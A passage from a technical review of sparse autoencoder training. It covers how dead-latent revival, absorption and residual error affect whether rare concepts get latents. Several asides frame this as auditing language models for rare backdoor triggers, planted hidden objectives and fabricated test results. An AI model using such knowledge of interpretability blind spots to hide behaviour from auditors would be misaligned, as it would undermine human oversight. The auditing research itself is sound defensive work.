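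However, missing one concept rarely ruins a reconstruction. If the concept accounts for 5% of the squared length of the activation, the error on that input rises from 10% to 15%, so $R$ is only 1.5. The chance that any of 1,000 dead latents draws the input falls to 0.3%. Over four rounds, accounting for the chance that the concept isn't in the sample, the probability that a latent draws an input containing it is roughly 1 in 1,100. For an equally strong concept present on one token in 10,000, we'd expect about one latent to do so over the four rounds.

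Even when resampling draws an input that contains the rare concept, the new latent points towards the whole activation, not just the part that the SAE missed. In this example, its cosine similarity with the concept is about 0.22, and most of its direction comes from the rest of the activation. The concept next appears about 1,200 steps later on average, and until then the latent is trained on other inputs that resemble the one it copied.

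Resampling works better for concepts that are missing but not especially rare. In the earlier example of two concepts and two latents, one latent represents the common concept and the other is dead. The common concept's loss is zero, so every draw would pick the rare concept if the sample contained it.

### Training dead latents on the residual

Instead of moving dead latents all at once, a method can give them a gradient. Anthropic's January 2024 update describes ghost gradients, which apply to any latent that hasn't fired for 2 million tokens. Let $e = x-\hat{x}$ be the residual, $h$ the pre-activations of the dead latents and $W_{\text{dead}}$ their decoder columns. The method adds this term to the loss:

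$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\big\|e - s\,W_{\text{dead}}\exp(h)\big\|^2$$

The factor $s$ makes the dead latents' output half as long as the residual, and $c$ makes the whole term equal the ordinary reconstruction loss. Training treats both as constants. The exponential replaces ReLU because its value and slope are always positive, so every dead latent gets a gradient on every token. Since the output is shorter than the residual, the gradient tends to raise the pre-activations until the latents fire again.

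Gao and colleagues' AuxK is similar but simpler. On each token, it takes the dead latents with the highest activations, typically 512 of them, and trains them to reconstruct the residual:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the residual, and $\alpha$ is usually $1/32$. AuxK increases training compute by about 10%, while ghost gradients roughly double it.

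The residual contains whatever the dictionary has failed to represent, but both methods average their loss over tokens, so the most common parts of the residual have the most influence. In the earlier example with five concepts, a dictionary of three latents covers Python code, legal writing and cooking, leaving chess and nerve agents in the residual. Chess is present on 1% of inputs and contributes 0.01 to the average squared residual, while nerve agents are present on 0.01% and contribute 0.0001. A revived latent therefore reduces the auxiliary loss 100 times as much by representing chess as by representing nerve agents.

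Revived latents can also go to common concepts that the SAE already reconstructs, but imperfectly. If the SAE misses 5% of the squared strength of Python code, which is present on 20% of inputs, that also adds 0.01 to the residual. A second latent for Python code could therefore reduce the error as much as one for chess. A latent for nerve agents would reduce it most only after other latents had removed nearly all of the error from these more common concepts.

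Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients also fail to fix deaths caused by a large mean in the activations. They suspect that the exponential is too close to zero for latents with very negative pre-activations. In Anthropic's version, $s$ would cancel any shrinkage shared by all the dead latents, so this explanation best fits the latents whose pre-activations are furthest below zero. Other versions may behave differently, since *A note on ghost grads* describes several implementations as confused.

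### Making every latent fire

Some methods make silent latents fire without choosing what they should fire on. Anthropic's January 2025 training recipe includes a small penalty, called the pre-act loss, on every latent that doesn't fire on a token. The penalty grows with the gap between the latent's pre-activation and its firing threshold, which pushes the latent to fire more easily. Each time a latent doesn't fire, the penalty moves its encoder weights a little towards that token's activation. Over many tokens, a dead latent's weights move towards the average activation, which depends mostly on common concepts. The latent can only specialize later, through the reconstruction loss.

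The recipe also sets each latent's starting bias so that it fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs, where $m$ is the number of latents. That is about 8% of inputs for a dictionary of 131,072 latents and about 1 in 3,400 for one of 34 million. Latents therefore start out firing far more often than a latent for a rare concept should. Anthropic considers both steps important for avoiding dead latents but gives no figures on which concepts the latents end up representing.

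A TopK SAE assigns each token the $k$ latents that respond most strongly to it. Feature Choice SAEs, a 2024 design by Ayonrinde that Chaudhry and colleagues mention as a related approach, instead assign each latent the tokens in the batch to which it responds most strongly, so every latent gets inputs. With 131,072 latents, batches of 4,096 tokens and an average of 32 active latents per token, each latent gets one token per batch if all latents get the same number.

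Guaranteeing a latent a place in every batch does not by itself protect the rare concept it represents, because the latent then has to select tokens far more often than the concept appears. A concept found on one token in 10 million appears in only about one batch in 2,400, and in the remaining batches its latent has to select something else. Unless its activation on those other tokens is close to zero, nearly all of its training comes from the wrong inputs.

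Chaudhry and colleagues' adaptive penalty goes further in favouring common concepts, because it weighs most heavily on the least active latents. It multiplies each latent's L1 penalty by

$$w_i = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{h}_i+\epsilon}},\;0.01,\;10\right)$$

where $\bar{h}_i$ is a running average of the latent's activation over all tokens, $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of that average among the most active 5% of latents, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The clip keeps the result between 0.01 and 10.

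To keep a latent with the maximum weight, a concept has to be 10 times as strong as it would have to be under an ordinary L1 penalty of the same size. This also affects concepts that aren't extremely rare. If the reference latents fire on one token in 10, an equally strong latent reaches the maximum weight once its firing rate falls to about one token in 1,000.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the warmup that protects new latents from these weights lasts 4,000 steps, or about 16 million tokens. That may be enough for common concepts, but a concept that occurs once every 10 million tokens would appear only once or twice during the warmup.

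### Rare latents mistaken for dead ones

A revival method can treat a working latent as dead if its concept is so rare that the latent never fires during the method's window. The table shows how likely this is, again assuming that firings are independent.

| Method | Silent for | Fires once in 1 million tokens | Once in 10 million | Once in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, Bricken and colleagues | 102 million tokens | Almost 0% | 0.004% | 36% |
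| AuxK, Gao and colleagues | 10 million tokens | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| Ghost gradients, Anthropic | 2 million tokens | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| AuxK, Simon and colleagues | 256,000 examples | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |

Mistaking a rare latent for a dead one does the most damage in resampling, because resampling overwrites the latent completely. A latent that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has about an 83% chance of being silent throughout at least one of the four windows and being overwritten. The windows are long enough to protect latents that fire once in 10 million tokens.

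AuxK uses a shorter window but changes latents more gradually. If it wrongly treats a working latent as dead, it updates that latent using residuals that may have nothing to do with the latent's concept. Gao and colleagues note that this sets a rough minimum frequency of one firing in 10 million tokens for their latents, although the small weight on the auxiliary loss may allow lower frequencies. If AuxK used a window of 256,000 tokens on a language model, even latents that fire once in a million tokens would get these updates most of the time.

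No experiment here shows how many useful latents are lost this way. AuxK could also improve latents that fire rarely because they are badly placed. In Gao and colleagues' dictionaries, the plot of firing frequencies had a single hump, without the ultralow density cluster that Bricken and colleagues found.

### Effects on death rates and loss

Gao and colleagues' figures of 90% and 7% dead latents come from different experiments. The 90% comes from dictionaries of 2 million latents trained on GPT-2 small, and the 7% from a dictionary of 16 million trained on GPT-4, so the drop does not directly measure the effect of AuxK on one dictionary. In the GPT-2 experiment, the number of dead latents generally fell during training, after an early spike, when Gao and colleagues used either AuxK or a particular way of initializing the SAE, or both.

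That method, called tied initialization, starts each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder column. This may help because the latent is then useful from the start. When it fires, the input contains some of its direction, and the decoder adds that direction to the reconstruction. If the encoder and decoder directions are unrelated, firing mostly adds error, and training pushes the activation down. Tied initialization therefore prevents deaths without steering any latent towards a missing concept.

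In January 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that more than half the latents in very large dictionaries could die even with resampling, while ghost gradients left very few dead latents and often none. With the same number of live latents, ghost gradients also performed at least as well as resampling.

A month later, Anthropic reported that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. The team had also found a bug that treated all latents as dead at the start of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse, which suggests that the extra gradient can help latents that aren't dead. By March, Anthropic had made other changes to training that replaced several of its earlier improvements.

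In April, Anthropic dropped both resampling and ghost gradients. Neither had lowered the loss, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training without them. The new training method started the encoder and decoder in the same directions, as Gao and colleagues did, and introduced the L1 penalty gradually. It worked for dictionaries of up to a few million latents, so most deaths at this scale were evidently preventable without choosing new targets for dead latents. But 65% of latents were dead in Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, published the same year, so the problem remained at larger sizes.

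Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 30,000 steps, with and without resampling after the first 5,000, and the resampled SAE ended with a lower loss. They see this as evidence that resampling helps training escape the poor solutions their theory predicts. But the lower loss could come from better reconstruction of common concepts. The run also used only about 123 million tokens, so a concept found on one token in 10 million would have appeared about 12 times.

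Utilization can improve while reconstruction gets worse. On Pythia 70M with about 128 active latents, Chaudhry and colleagues' method left 3% of latents dead, compared with 12% for plain TopK. The most active tenth of latents accounted for 48% of total activation, down from 86%, but explained variance fell from 90% to 85%. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that underused dictionaries may miss rare, important concepts, but they don't test this.

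### Why AuxK fails when the mean is large

Latents that die because of a large mean activation are particularly hard to revive. Simon and colleagues studied recovery on artificial data, where they could set $\gamma$, the size of the mean relative to the variation around it. At $\gamma = 20$, latents that were dead only because they never ranked in the top $k$ recovered within about 200,000 steps, with or without AuxK, as the latents that did rank there shrank.

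Latents whose pre-activations were always negative recovered much more slowly. They can fire again only if the SAE's shared bias learns to subtract the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents stayed dead for the whole run, while the others recovered almost as before.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. The gradient for an encoder weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so a large mean produces large gradients for the weights but not for the bias. The alive latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that the bias would have learned from. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights at $\gamma = 20$, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 120,000 steps. In normal training, it reached only about 87% after a million steps. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after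 2 million steps.

AuxK mainly helps by preventing further deaths while the winning latents are shrinking. At $\gamma = 20$ without AuxK, about one latent fell permanently below zero for every two that escaped death by TopK. With AuxK, almost none did. At $\gamma = 30$, new deaths roughly cancelled the recoveries with or without AuxK. AuxK doesn't make the bias learn faster, and it can't directly train the always-negative latents because it applies ReLU before using them to reconstruct the residual.

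The absolute size of the mean also matters for recovery. One layer of ESM3 and the tested layer of AlphaFold3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead. But AlphaFold3's mean is about 160 times as long, so its bias has to move much further. After the same amount of training, the share of dead latents had fallen to 83% on ESM3 but was still 98% on AlphaFold3.

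Mean-centering avoids the wait by setting the bias to the centre of the activations before training starts. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations, because a few extreme tokens can pull the mean far from the rest. On one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, subtracting the mean raised the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 58% to 92%, while subtracting the geometric median lowered it to zero.

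On a middle layer of ESM3 with $\gamma$ of about 8, roughly 75% of latents were dead by the end of ordinary training. AuxK reduced that share to about 25%, and mean-centering kept it near zero throughout training.

Mean-centering doesn't replace every other countermeasure. Gao and colleagues also started their bias at the geometric median and still needed AuxK or tied initialization to keep most of their latents alive.

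### Whether the regained concepts were rare

Simon and colleagues' study is the most useful for this question because they also tested whether preventing latents from dying improves concept coverage. They took 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, and checked how well individual latents from the same ESM3 layer detected them in 10,000 protein sequences. They counted a concept as captured if some latent had an F1 score above 0.7. F1 is high only when a latent finds most instances of a concept and rarely fires on anything else.

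| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts captured, ordinary training | Concepts captured, with mean-centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

With 8,192 latents, mean-centering raised coverage from 39% of the concepts to 68%. This is strong evidence that preventing death caused by the mean can accompany a large gain in coverage. But Simon and colleagues don't report how common the regained concepts were, and their selection method makes it less likely that the test included very rare ones. Of 833 initial concepts, they kept those that had already shown an F1 score above 0.3 in ESM2, a related protein model, to leave out concepts unlikely to have a latent. If rare concepts are less likely to have one, this step would have removed many of them.

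The number of sequences also limits how rare a concept the test can cover. A concept found in one protein in 10,000 would appear about once, which isn't enough to measure how well a latent detects it. So even the rarest concepts in this test are probably much more common than a backdoor trigger that occurs once in 10 million tokens.

There's also little reason to assume that the regained concepts were rare, since a large mean kills latents based on their starting direction. An SAE that loses most of its latents this way could miss common concepts too, and mean-centering would bring those back.

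The extra alive latents may not explain the whole gain either. Mean-centering added 39 concepts to the smallest dictionary, but quadrupling that dictionary's size added only 27 more. The smallest mean-centered dictionary captured 100 concepts, while the largest ordinary one captured 73. If 75% of the latents in the largest ordinary dictionary were dead, the two had roughly the same number of alive latents. That comparison is uncertain, because the concept test used 16 active latents per input and the 75% figure may come from SAEs with 64. Still, it suggests that mean-centering produced better latents as well as more alive ones.

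Another result on ESM3 shows that fewer dead latents need not mean better coverage. Simon and colleagues rescaled each activation vector to a standard length, a common preparation step for SAE training. This reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than with ordinary training.

Mean-centering had a similar effect on their artificial data. At $\gamma = 40$, it raised the average similarity between the true concepts and their closest learned directions from 0.38 to 0.97. All 100 concepts in that data were equally common, so this result can't show whether the recovered concepts tend to be rarer than the others.

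None of these studies measures how revival affects concepts of different frequencies. To test this directly, researchers could train matched SAEs with and without each method on data where concepts differ only in frequency, then compare the coverage of common and rare concepts. For ESM3, they could get a first answer from the existing results by counting how many proteins contain each of the 187 concepts and checking whether mean-centering mainly added the rarer ones.

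## How rare concepts are lost when every latent is alive

Even when every latent in an SAE is alive, most of them can represent just a few common concepts. Latents can also fail to activate on some cases of the concept they seem to represent, and the SAE can leave other concepts in its reconstruction residual. Counting dead latents does not reveal any of these problems.

### Many latents for one common concept

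Many concepts vary continuously, whereas the simplest version of the allocation argument treats a concept as either present or absent and needing only one latent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations on text about ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. They found smooth, curved shapes on which similar values lie close together. An SAE can tile such a shape, with each latent covering a small piece of it.

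Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one fired on a shorter arc, and the total loss kept falling slightly until it levelled off after dozens of latents.

To find out when tiling takes latents away from rare concepts, they keep their power law for concept frequencies, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and assume that $n$ latents reduce the loss on a concept to $n^{-\beta}$. In the best dictionary, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes. This gives

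$$n_i \;\propto\; p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \;\propto\; i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta > \alpha$, the number of concepts with a latent grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the latents no matter how large the dictionary gets, and the number of concepts with a latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents cover only five times as many concepts.

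Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common concept was continuous, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$. A dictionary of 100 million latents covered 3 million concepts, which a $\beta$ of about 0.05 reproduces. The other 97 million latents went to the continuous concept. The rarest concept to get a latent was about 190 times as common as it would have been with one latent per concept. By comparison, dead latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary raised the frequency a concept needed to get a latent by a factor of about 2.8.

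#### Reasons to doubt the extreme case

Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs behave this way. The points on their circle were all equally far from the centre, whereas real concepts can vary in strength. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. The SAE had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along an axis. They consider this the strongest argument against the extreme case.

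Their estimates of $\alpha$ are also uncertain. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models, the firing frequency of latents falls with rank as a power law, with an exponent of 0.57 in one dictionary and 0.74 in another. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be between −0.43 and −0.26, below any positive $\beta$. The Claude 3 Sonnet thresholds, which fit Zipf's law, also suggest a lower $\alpha$, near zero. Neither estimate is conclusive, because tiling would change how often latents fire.

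Finally, latents that tile a shape very finely should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the dictionary they investigated, which had about 262,000 latents, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired across more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, so their dead neighbours are more likely to be leftover copies of common concepts than lost detectors of rare ones.

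Similarity of direction is an imperfect test, because latents that cover different parts of a shape can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead measured how many latents it took to reconstruct each shape, using five SAE designs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The number was well above the shape's dimension. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the final digit and others for the decade. Real SAEs evidently use more latents than necessary on continuous concepts, but this experiment didn't measure how many rare concepts lose a latent as a result.

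#### Finding tiled concepts

Bhalla and colleagues look for latents whose firing patterns depend on each other. They set $s_i$ to $+1$ when latent $i$ is on and $-1$ when it is off, and fit a model from physics, the Ising model:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big)$$

The $h_i$ terms account for how often each latent fires by itself. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two latents tend to fire together, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other. Latents for the same continuous concept form a group with strong couplings of either sign. In a test with latents for days, colours and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three concepts, but the similarity of the latents' directions did not. The method also found a group for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text, which nobody had been looking for.

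An auditor could compare the number of latents in each group with the dimension of the shape they represent. If the number were much larger, it would mean that the dictionary is using latents for fine detail when they could have represented other concepts. Bhalla and colleagues warn that the grouping is unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing. Latents that each cover a very small part of a shape are also hard to group. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together only about once in 100 million tokens, so if they never fire together in a smaller sample, that doesn't show that they exclude each other.

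### A general latent with silent exceptions

A dictionary can have a latent for a concept and still miss many of its occurrences. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this while studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Another latent, 1085, fires on variants of "short" and also supplies the information about the first letter, which the researchers call feature absorption. Removing latent 1085's contribution made the model worse at naming that letter, but the effect disappeared if they first took the "starts with S" direction out of the latent.

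Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1, and all decoder columns have length one. Without absorption, both latents fire on "short". With absorption, the decoder column of the "short" latent points halfway between the two directions, and the encoder of the S latent subtracts the "short" direction, so the S latent does not fire on "short".

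| Word | Activation of the S latent | Activation of the "short" latent | L1 penalty, as a multiple of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand", with or without absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "short", without absorption | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "short", with absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Reconstruction is perfect in every row, so the loss is lower with absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption goes from none to complete. Their proof lets the decoder column grow longer, which reduces the penalty on "short" from 2 to 1, but the conclusion also holds for columns of fixed length.

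They confirmed this with an SAE that had four latents for four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one concept occurred only alongside another, its latent absorbed the other concept, even though all four latents were alive. In real models, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominates. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to partial absorption and to absorption shared among several latents.

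#### Which concept benefits

Absorption benefits the specific concept, which is also the rarer one because it never occurs without the general one. Its latent fires reliably and lowers the loss slightly more than it would without absorption. With $\lambda = 0.1$, giving "short" its own latent lowers the loss by 0.96 per occurrence with absorption, compared with 0.90 without it. This gain is small when concepts differ in frequency by factors of thousands.

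Merging concepts can also free a latent for another concept. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the absorption paper, describes an SAE with five latents for 20 concepts. When two of the concepts occurred only with a third, the SAE used two latents for all three. It used the freed latent for a concept it had previously left out, which was rarer than those three but stronger.

An auditor who uses a general latent as an alarm can miss cases that a more specific latent has absorbed. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for deception and another for fabricated test results. If the specific latent absorbs the fabrication cases, the deception latent does not fire on them, and the description of the latent that does fire may not mention deception. Forms of deception too rare to have their own latent are less exposed to this problem, because no specific latent can absorb them. As a dictionary grows and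 more of these forms get their own latents, the general latent can fail to fire on more cases.

#### Finding the exceptions

If an auditor has labelled examples of the general concept, a probe can reveal cases that the concept's main latents miss. Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly while the main latents were silent, then removed other latents' contributions to find which one was responsible for the miss. The examples on which a latent fires most strongly can't reveal missed cases, because they include only cases that it detects.

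In July 2024, Anthropic researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, to rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short texts. They then checked whether the concept's latent fired on the relevant texts. The latents they had previously highlighted for neuroscience, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not fire on them. For example, the neuroscience latent missed a passage about molecules that stop nerve fibres from regrowing. Other latents often fired on the missed passages, so absorption may explain some of the misses, but the researchers couldn't explain all of them.

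This method also works best for common concepts. Anthropic didn't find enough relevant text to evaluate the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The 160,000 pieces of text contained about 20 million tokens, so a concept found on one token in 10 million would appear only about twice. For rare concepts, an auditor would have to search much more text or write examples for the test.

*Broken Latents* suggests a check that doesn't require naming the concept. In artificial data, when a latent mixes several concepts, the distribution of its activations has several distinct peaks. The post's technique for using these peaks has not worked well on real language models so far, possibly because the peaks overlap there.

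### Concepts left in the residual

In the same Anthropic update, the researcher Chris Olah discusses what he calls the dark matter of neural networks. A dictionary with 13 million features had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah reasons that if each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, most of them very rare. Some may be too rare for any practical dictionary to capture.

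As with the London boroughs, a model's ability to recall facts about a coffee shop doesn't prove that the shop has its own direction in the activations. But the note raises the possibility that rare concepts are important collectively even though each one is negligible. If a billion missing concepts each occurred on one token in a billion, each token would contain one of them on average.

#### Measuring the error

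In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted the matrix $B$ for which $Bx$ best predicts the residual $e = x-\hat{x}$ from the original activation $x$, using SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. This prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the residual was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

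They argue that concepts the SAE has not yet learned are mostly in the linearly predictable part. In the middle layers they studied, that part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one trained on the linearly predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

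These results don't measure how much of the residual consists of rare concepts. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the concepts it has learned perfectly, so that its residual contains only missing concepts, and these account for 20% of the variance in the activations. If learned and missing concepts are independent and spread evenly over all directions, the best linear prediction of the residual from the activation $x$ is $0.2x$, which explains 20% of the residual's variance. The other 80% would count as nonlinear, although it also comes entirely from missing concepts. A linear map can isolate missing concepts only if they lie in directions that the learned ones rarely use, which is hard when millions of concepts share fewer than 5,000 dimensions.

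The constant nonlinear part could therefore be a different kind of error, or it could include concepts too rare for even the largest dictionary in the study to capture. The data can't distinguish these explanations for very rare concepts, because Engels and colleagues used only about 247,000 activations. A concept found on one token in 10 million would have had about a 2% chance of appearing in that sample.

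The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers use "dark matter" to mean several different quantities. Dead latents and concepts with curved shapes can both add to the residual, so its size is not an estimate of the number of rare concepts.

#### Searching the residual

A simple way to check whether an SAE has lost a particular concept is to train one probe for it on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. If only the probe on the original activations works, the SAE has probably left the concept in its reconstruction error.

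When an auditor has no particular concept in mind, the length of the residual can help them choose which text to inspect. Engels and colleagues found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly, so a small SAE is enough to find much of this text. An auditor could also subtract the predicted error and look for tokens where the residual is unexpectedly long, although these studies don't test that.

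The most direct approach is to train a second dictionary on the residual. Wu and Che did this and recovered their planted objectives in all six runs. Because their reference dictionary came from four other language models, its residual was especially suitable for finding what was unusual about the audited model. The reference dictionary left 59% of the variance unexplained on Mistral and 73% on Qwen. But as with AuxK, a second dictionary is unlikely to form a latent for a concept that hardly occurs in the training text.

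Some of the remaining error is learnable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that, on clinical text, the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs left more linearly predictable error than SAEs trained specifically on such text.

### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks which concepts a dictionary could leave in the residual even if training worked perfectly. The theory uses the L1 loss and assumes that every input gets the best possible activations, without the limits of an encoder.

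Suppose a concept with direction $u$ and strength $a$ is present on a share $p$ of inputs but has no latent. Now take an existing latent with direction $w$ that is off on some inputs with the concept and on some without it. Turning the latent on slightly whenever the concept appears would reduce the error if $w$ points partly towards $u$, but it would also increase the penalty. In this case, Dorrell's condition for leaving the concept in the residual becomes

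$$-\frac{\lambda}{2ap} \;\le\; w\cdot u \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{2a(1-p)}$$

For a rare concept, the lower limit is below −1, so it has no effect, and the upper limit is close to $\lambda/2a$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 1$, the concept can stay in the residual if no such latent has a cosine similarity with it above about 0.05. This limit is almost the same whether the concept appears on one token in 1,000 or one in 10 million. The condition covers only small changes to existing latents, so it doesn't determine which concepts would be worth a new latent.

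A different limit applies if the dictionary can have as many latents as it needs. Adding a latent then reduces the loss whenever the residual on any single input is longer than $\lambda/2$, however rare that input is. In theory, no strong concept is too rare for an optimal dictionary of unlimited size. Rarity matters only because real dictionaries have a limited number of latents and are trained imperfectly.

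The condition is stricter for a concept that occurs only alongside a more general one. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the best direction for the dog latent includes a small part of the labrador direction, so not all of it is left in the residual. However, if labradors make up one in 1,000 dogs and both concepts are equally strong, that part is only about a thousandth of the labrador direction, which is too small for anyone reading the dog latent to notice.

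A related condition explains absorption. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another is active, so the dictionary can't have one latent for all dogs and another for all labradors. It either has a separate latent for each breed or keeps a dog latent that doesn't fire on labradors. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the general latent comes to mean "any dog without its own latent".

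#### When the dictionary no longer fits the text

Dorrell tested the condition on pairs of latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small. None of 14 million pairs violated it on the web text used for training, and there were no violations on English Wikipedia. There were violations on French and German Wikipedia, on computer code, and on activations from other layers of the model, where they increased with distance from the original layer.

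The violations show how a latent's meaning can change with the text. A latent for French loan words in English fires widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent fires. Another latent responds to stray spaces in prose but to indentation in code. In code, it fires whenever a third latent fires. That third latent responds to islands and beaches in web text and to nested indentation in code. The clearest violations of the condition on residuals also came from code, which suggests that the residual contained structure the dictionary could usefully have represented.

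An auditor could run this check before relying on a dictionary for text unlike its training data, such as a new language or programming code. Violations would suggest that the latents' descriptions may no longer apply and that useful concepts may be in the residual. Passing is much weaker evidence, partly because Dorrell tested only the 3,700 latents that fired often enough, which leaves out the rarest ones. Also, the earlier dictionary with latents for Python code, legal writing and cooking would pass if its concepts were independent and at right angles, even though it has no latent for nerve agents.

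## Training dictionaries to capture rare concepts

How rare a concept is depends on the text. Nerve agents, for example, rarely come up on web pages but often do in toxicology papers. Revival methods change how many latents are alive, not the training text. Researchers can instead change the text, or the weight of each input in the loss, so that a concept is no longer rare in the data the SAE learns from.

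### What selecting text can achieve

In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was roughly one over the number of alive latents. By that rule, a dictionary would need about 100 million alive latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens of general text. If researchers select text in which the concept appears once in 10,000 tokens, about 10,000 alive latents would be enough. A mix of selected and general text would require a number in between.

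| Selected text in the training data | Frequency of the concept | Alive latents needed for an even chance | Occurrences in 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 4 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 400 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

These numbers are optimistic because the rule comes from general text. Selecting toxicology papers also makes antidotes, dosages and laboratory animals more common, and those concepts compete for the same latents. Selection helps capture the target concept only to the extent that the target becomes more frequent than concepts that were previously more common.

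The supply of text is another limit. Ten billion tokens of general text contain only about 100 occurrences of this concept, enough for 1 million tokens of selected text at the example's density. To get more, researchers have to search a larger corpus, repeat the same passages or write new ones.

### Specialized SAEs

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) introduced Specialized SAEs, a method for capturing rare concepts within a chosen topic. They start with a small seed set of text on the topic, search a large corpus for related text, and fine-tune an existing general-purpose SAE on the results. For physics, they used 9,200 seed tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The SAE they fine-tuned had 16,384 latents and was originally trained on activations from Google's language model Gemma 2B.

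They compared several ways of searching. BM25 matches words and gives more weight to unusual ones. Dense retrieval turns each text into a vector and picks the texts whose vectors are most similar to those of the seed set. Either search can be followed by a reranking step, which compares the SAE's loss gradients on a candidate text $z$ and on the seed set $z'$:

$$\mathrm{score}(z) = \nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$$

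A high score means that a training step on $z$ should also lower the loss on the seed set.

To evaluate the SAEs, Muhamed and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured how well Gemma still predicted physics text. Dense retrieval did better than BM25, and reranking added a little. All of these did better than further training on unselected web text. BM25 and repeated training on the seed set both did much worse on physics questions and instructions, whose format differed from the seed text. Tests on toxic language gave similar results.

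Better predictions could come entirely from common physics concepts, so Muhamed and colleagues also looked at rare tokens. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens that its decoder direction promotes most strongly. They grouped the tokens in physics papers by frequency and counted how many in each group appeared on at least one list. The lists for the SAE fine-tuned on retrieved text included considerably more of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms, than the lists for one fine-tuned on unselected text.

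This evidence is encouraging but indirect. A latent's list depends only on its direction, so even a dead latent has a list. A token's presence on the list doesn't show that the latent fires when the corresponding concept is present.

### Giving badly reconstructed inputs more weight

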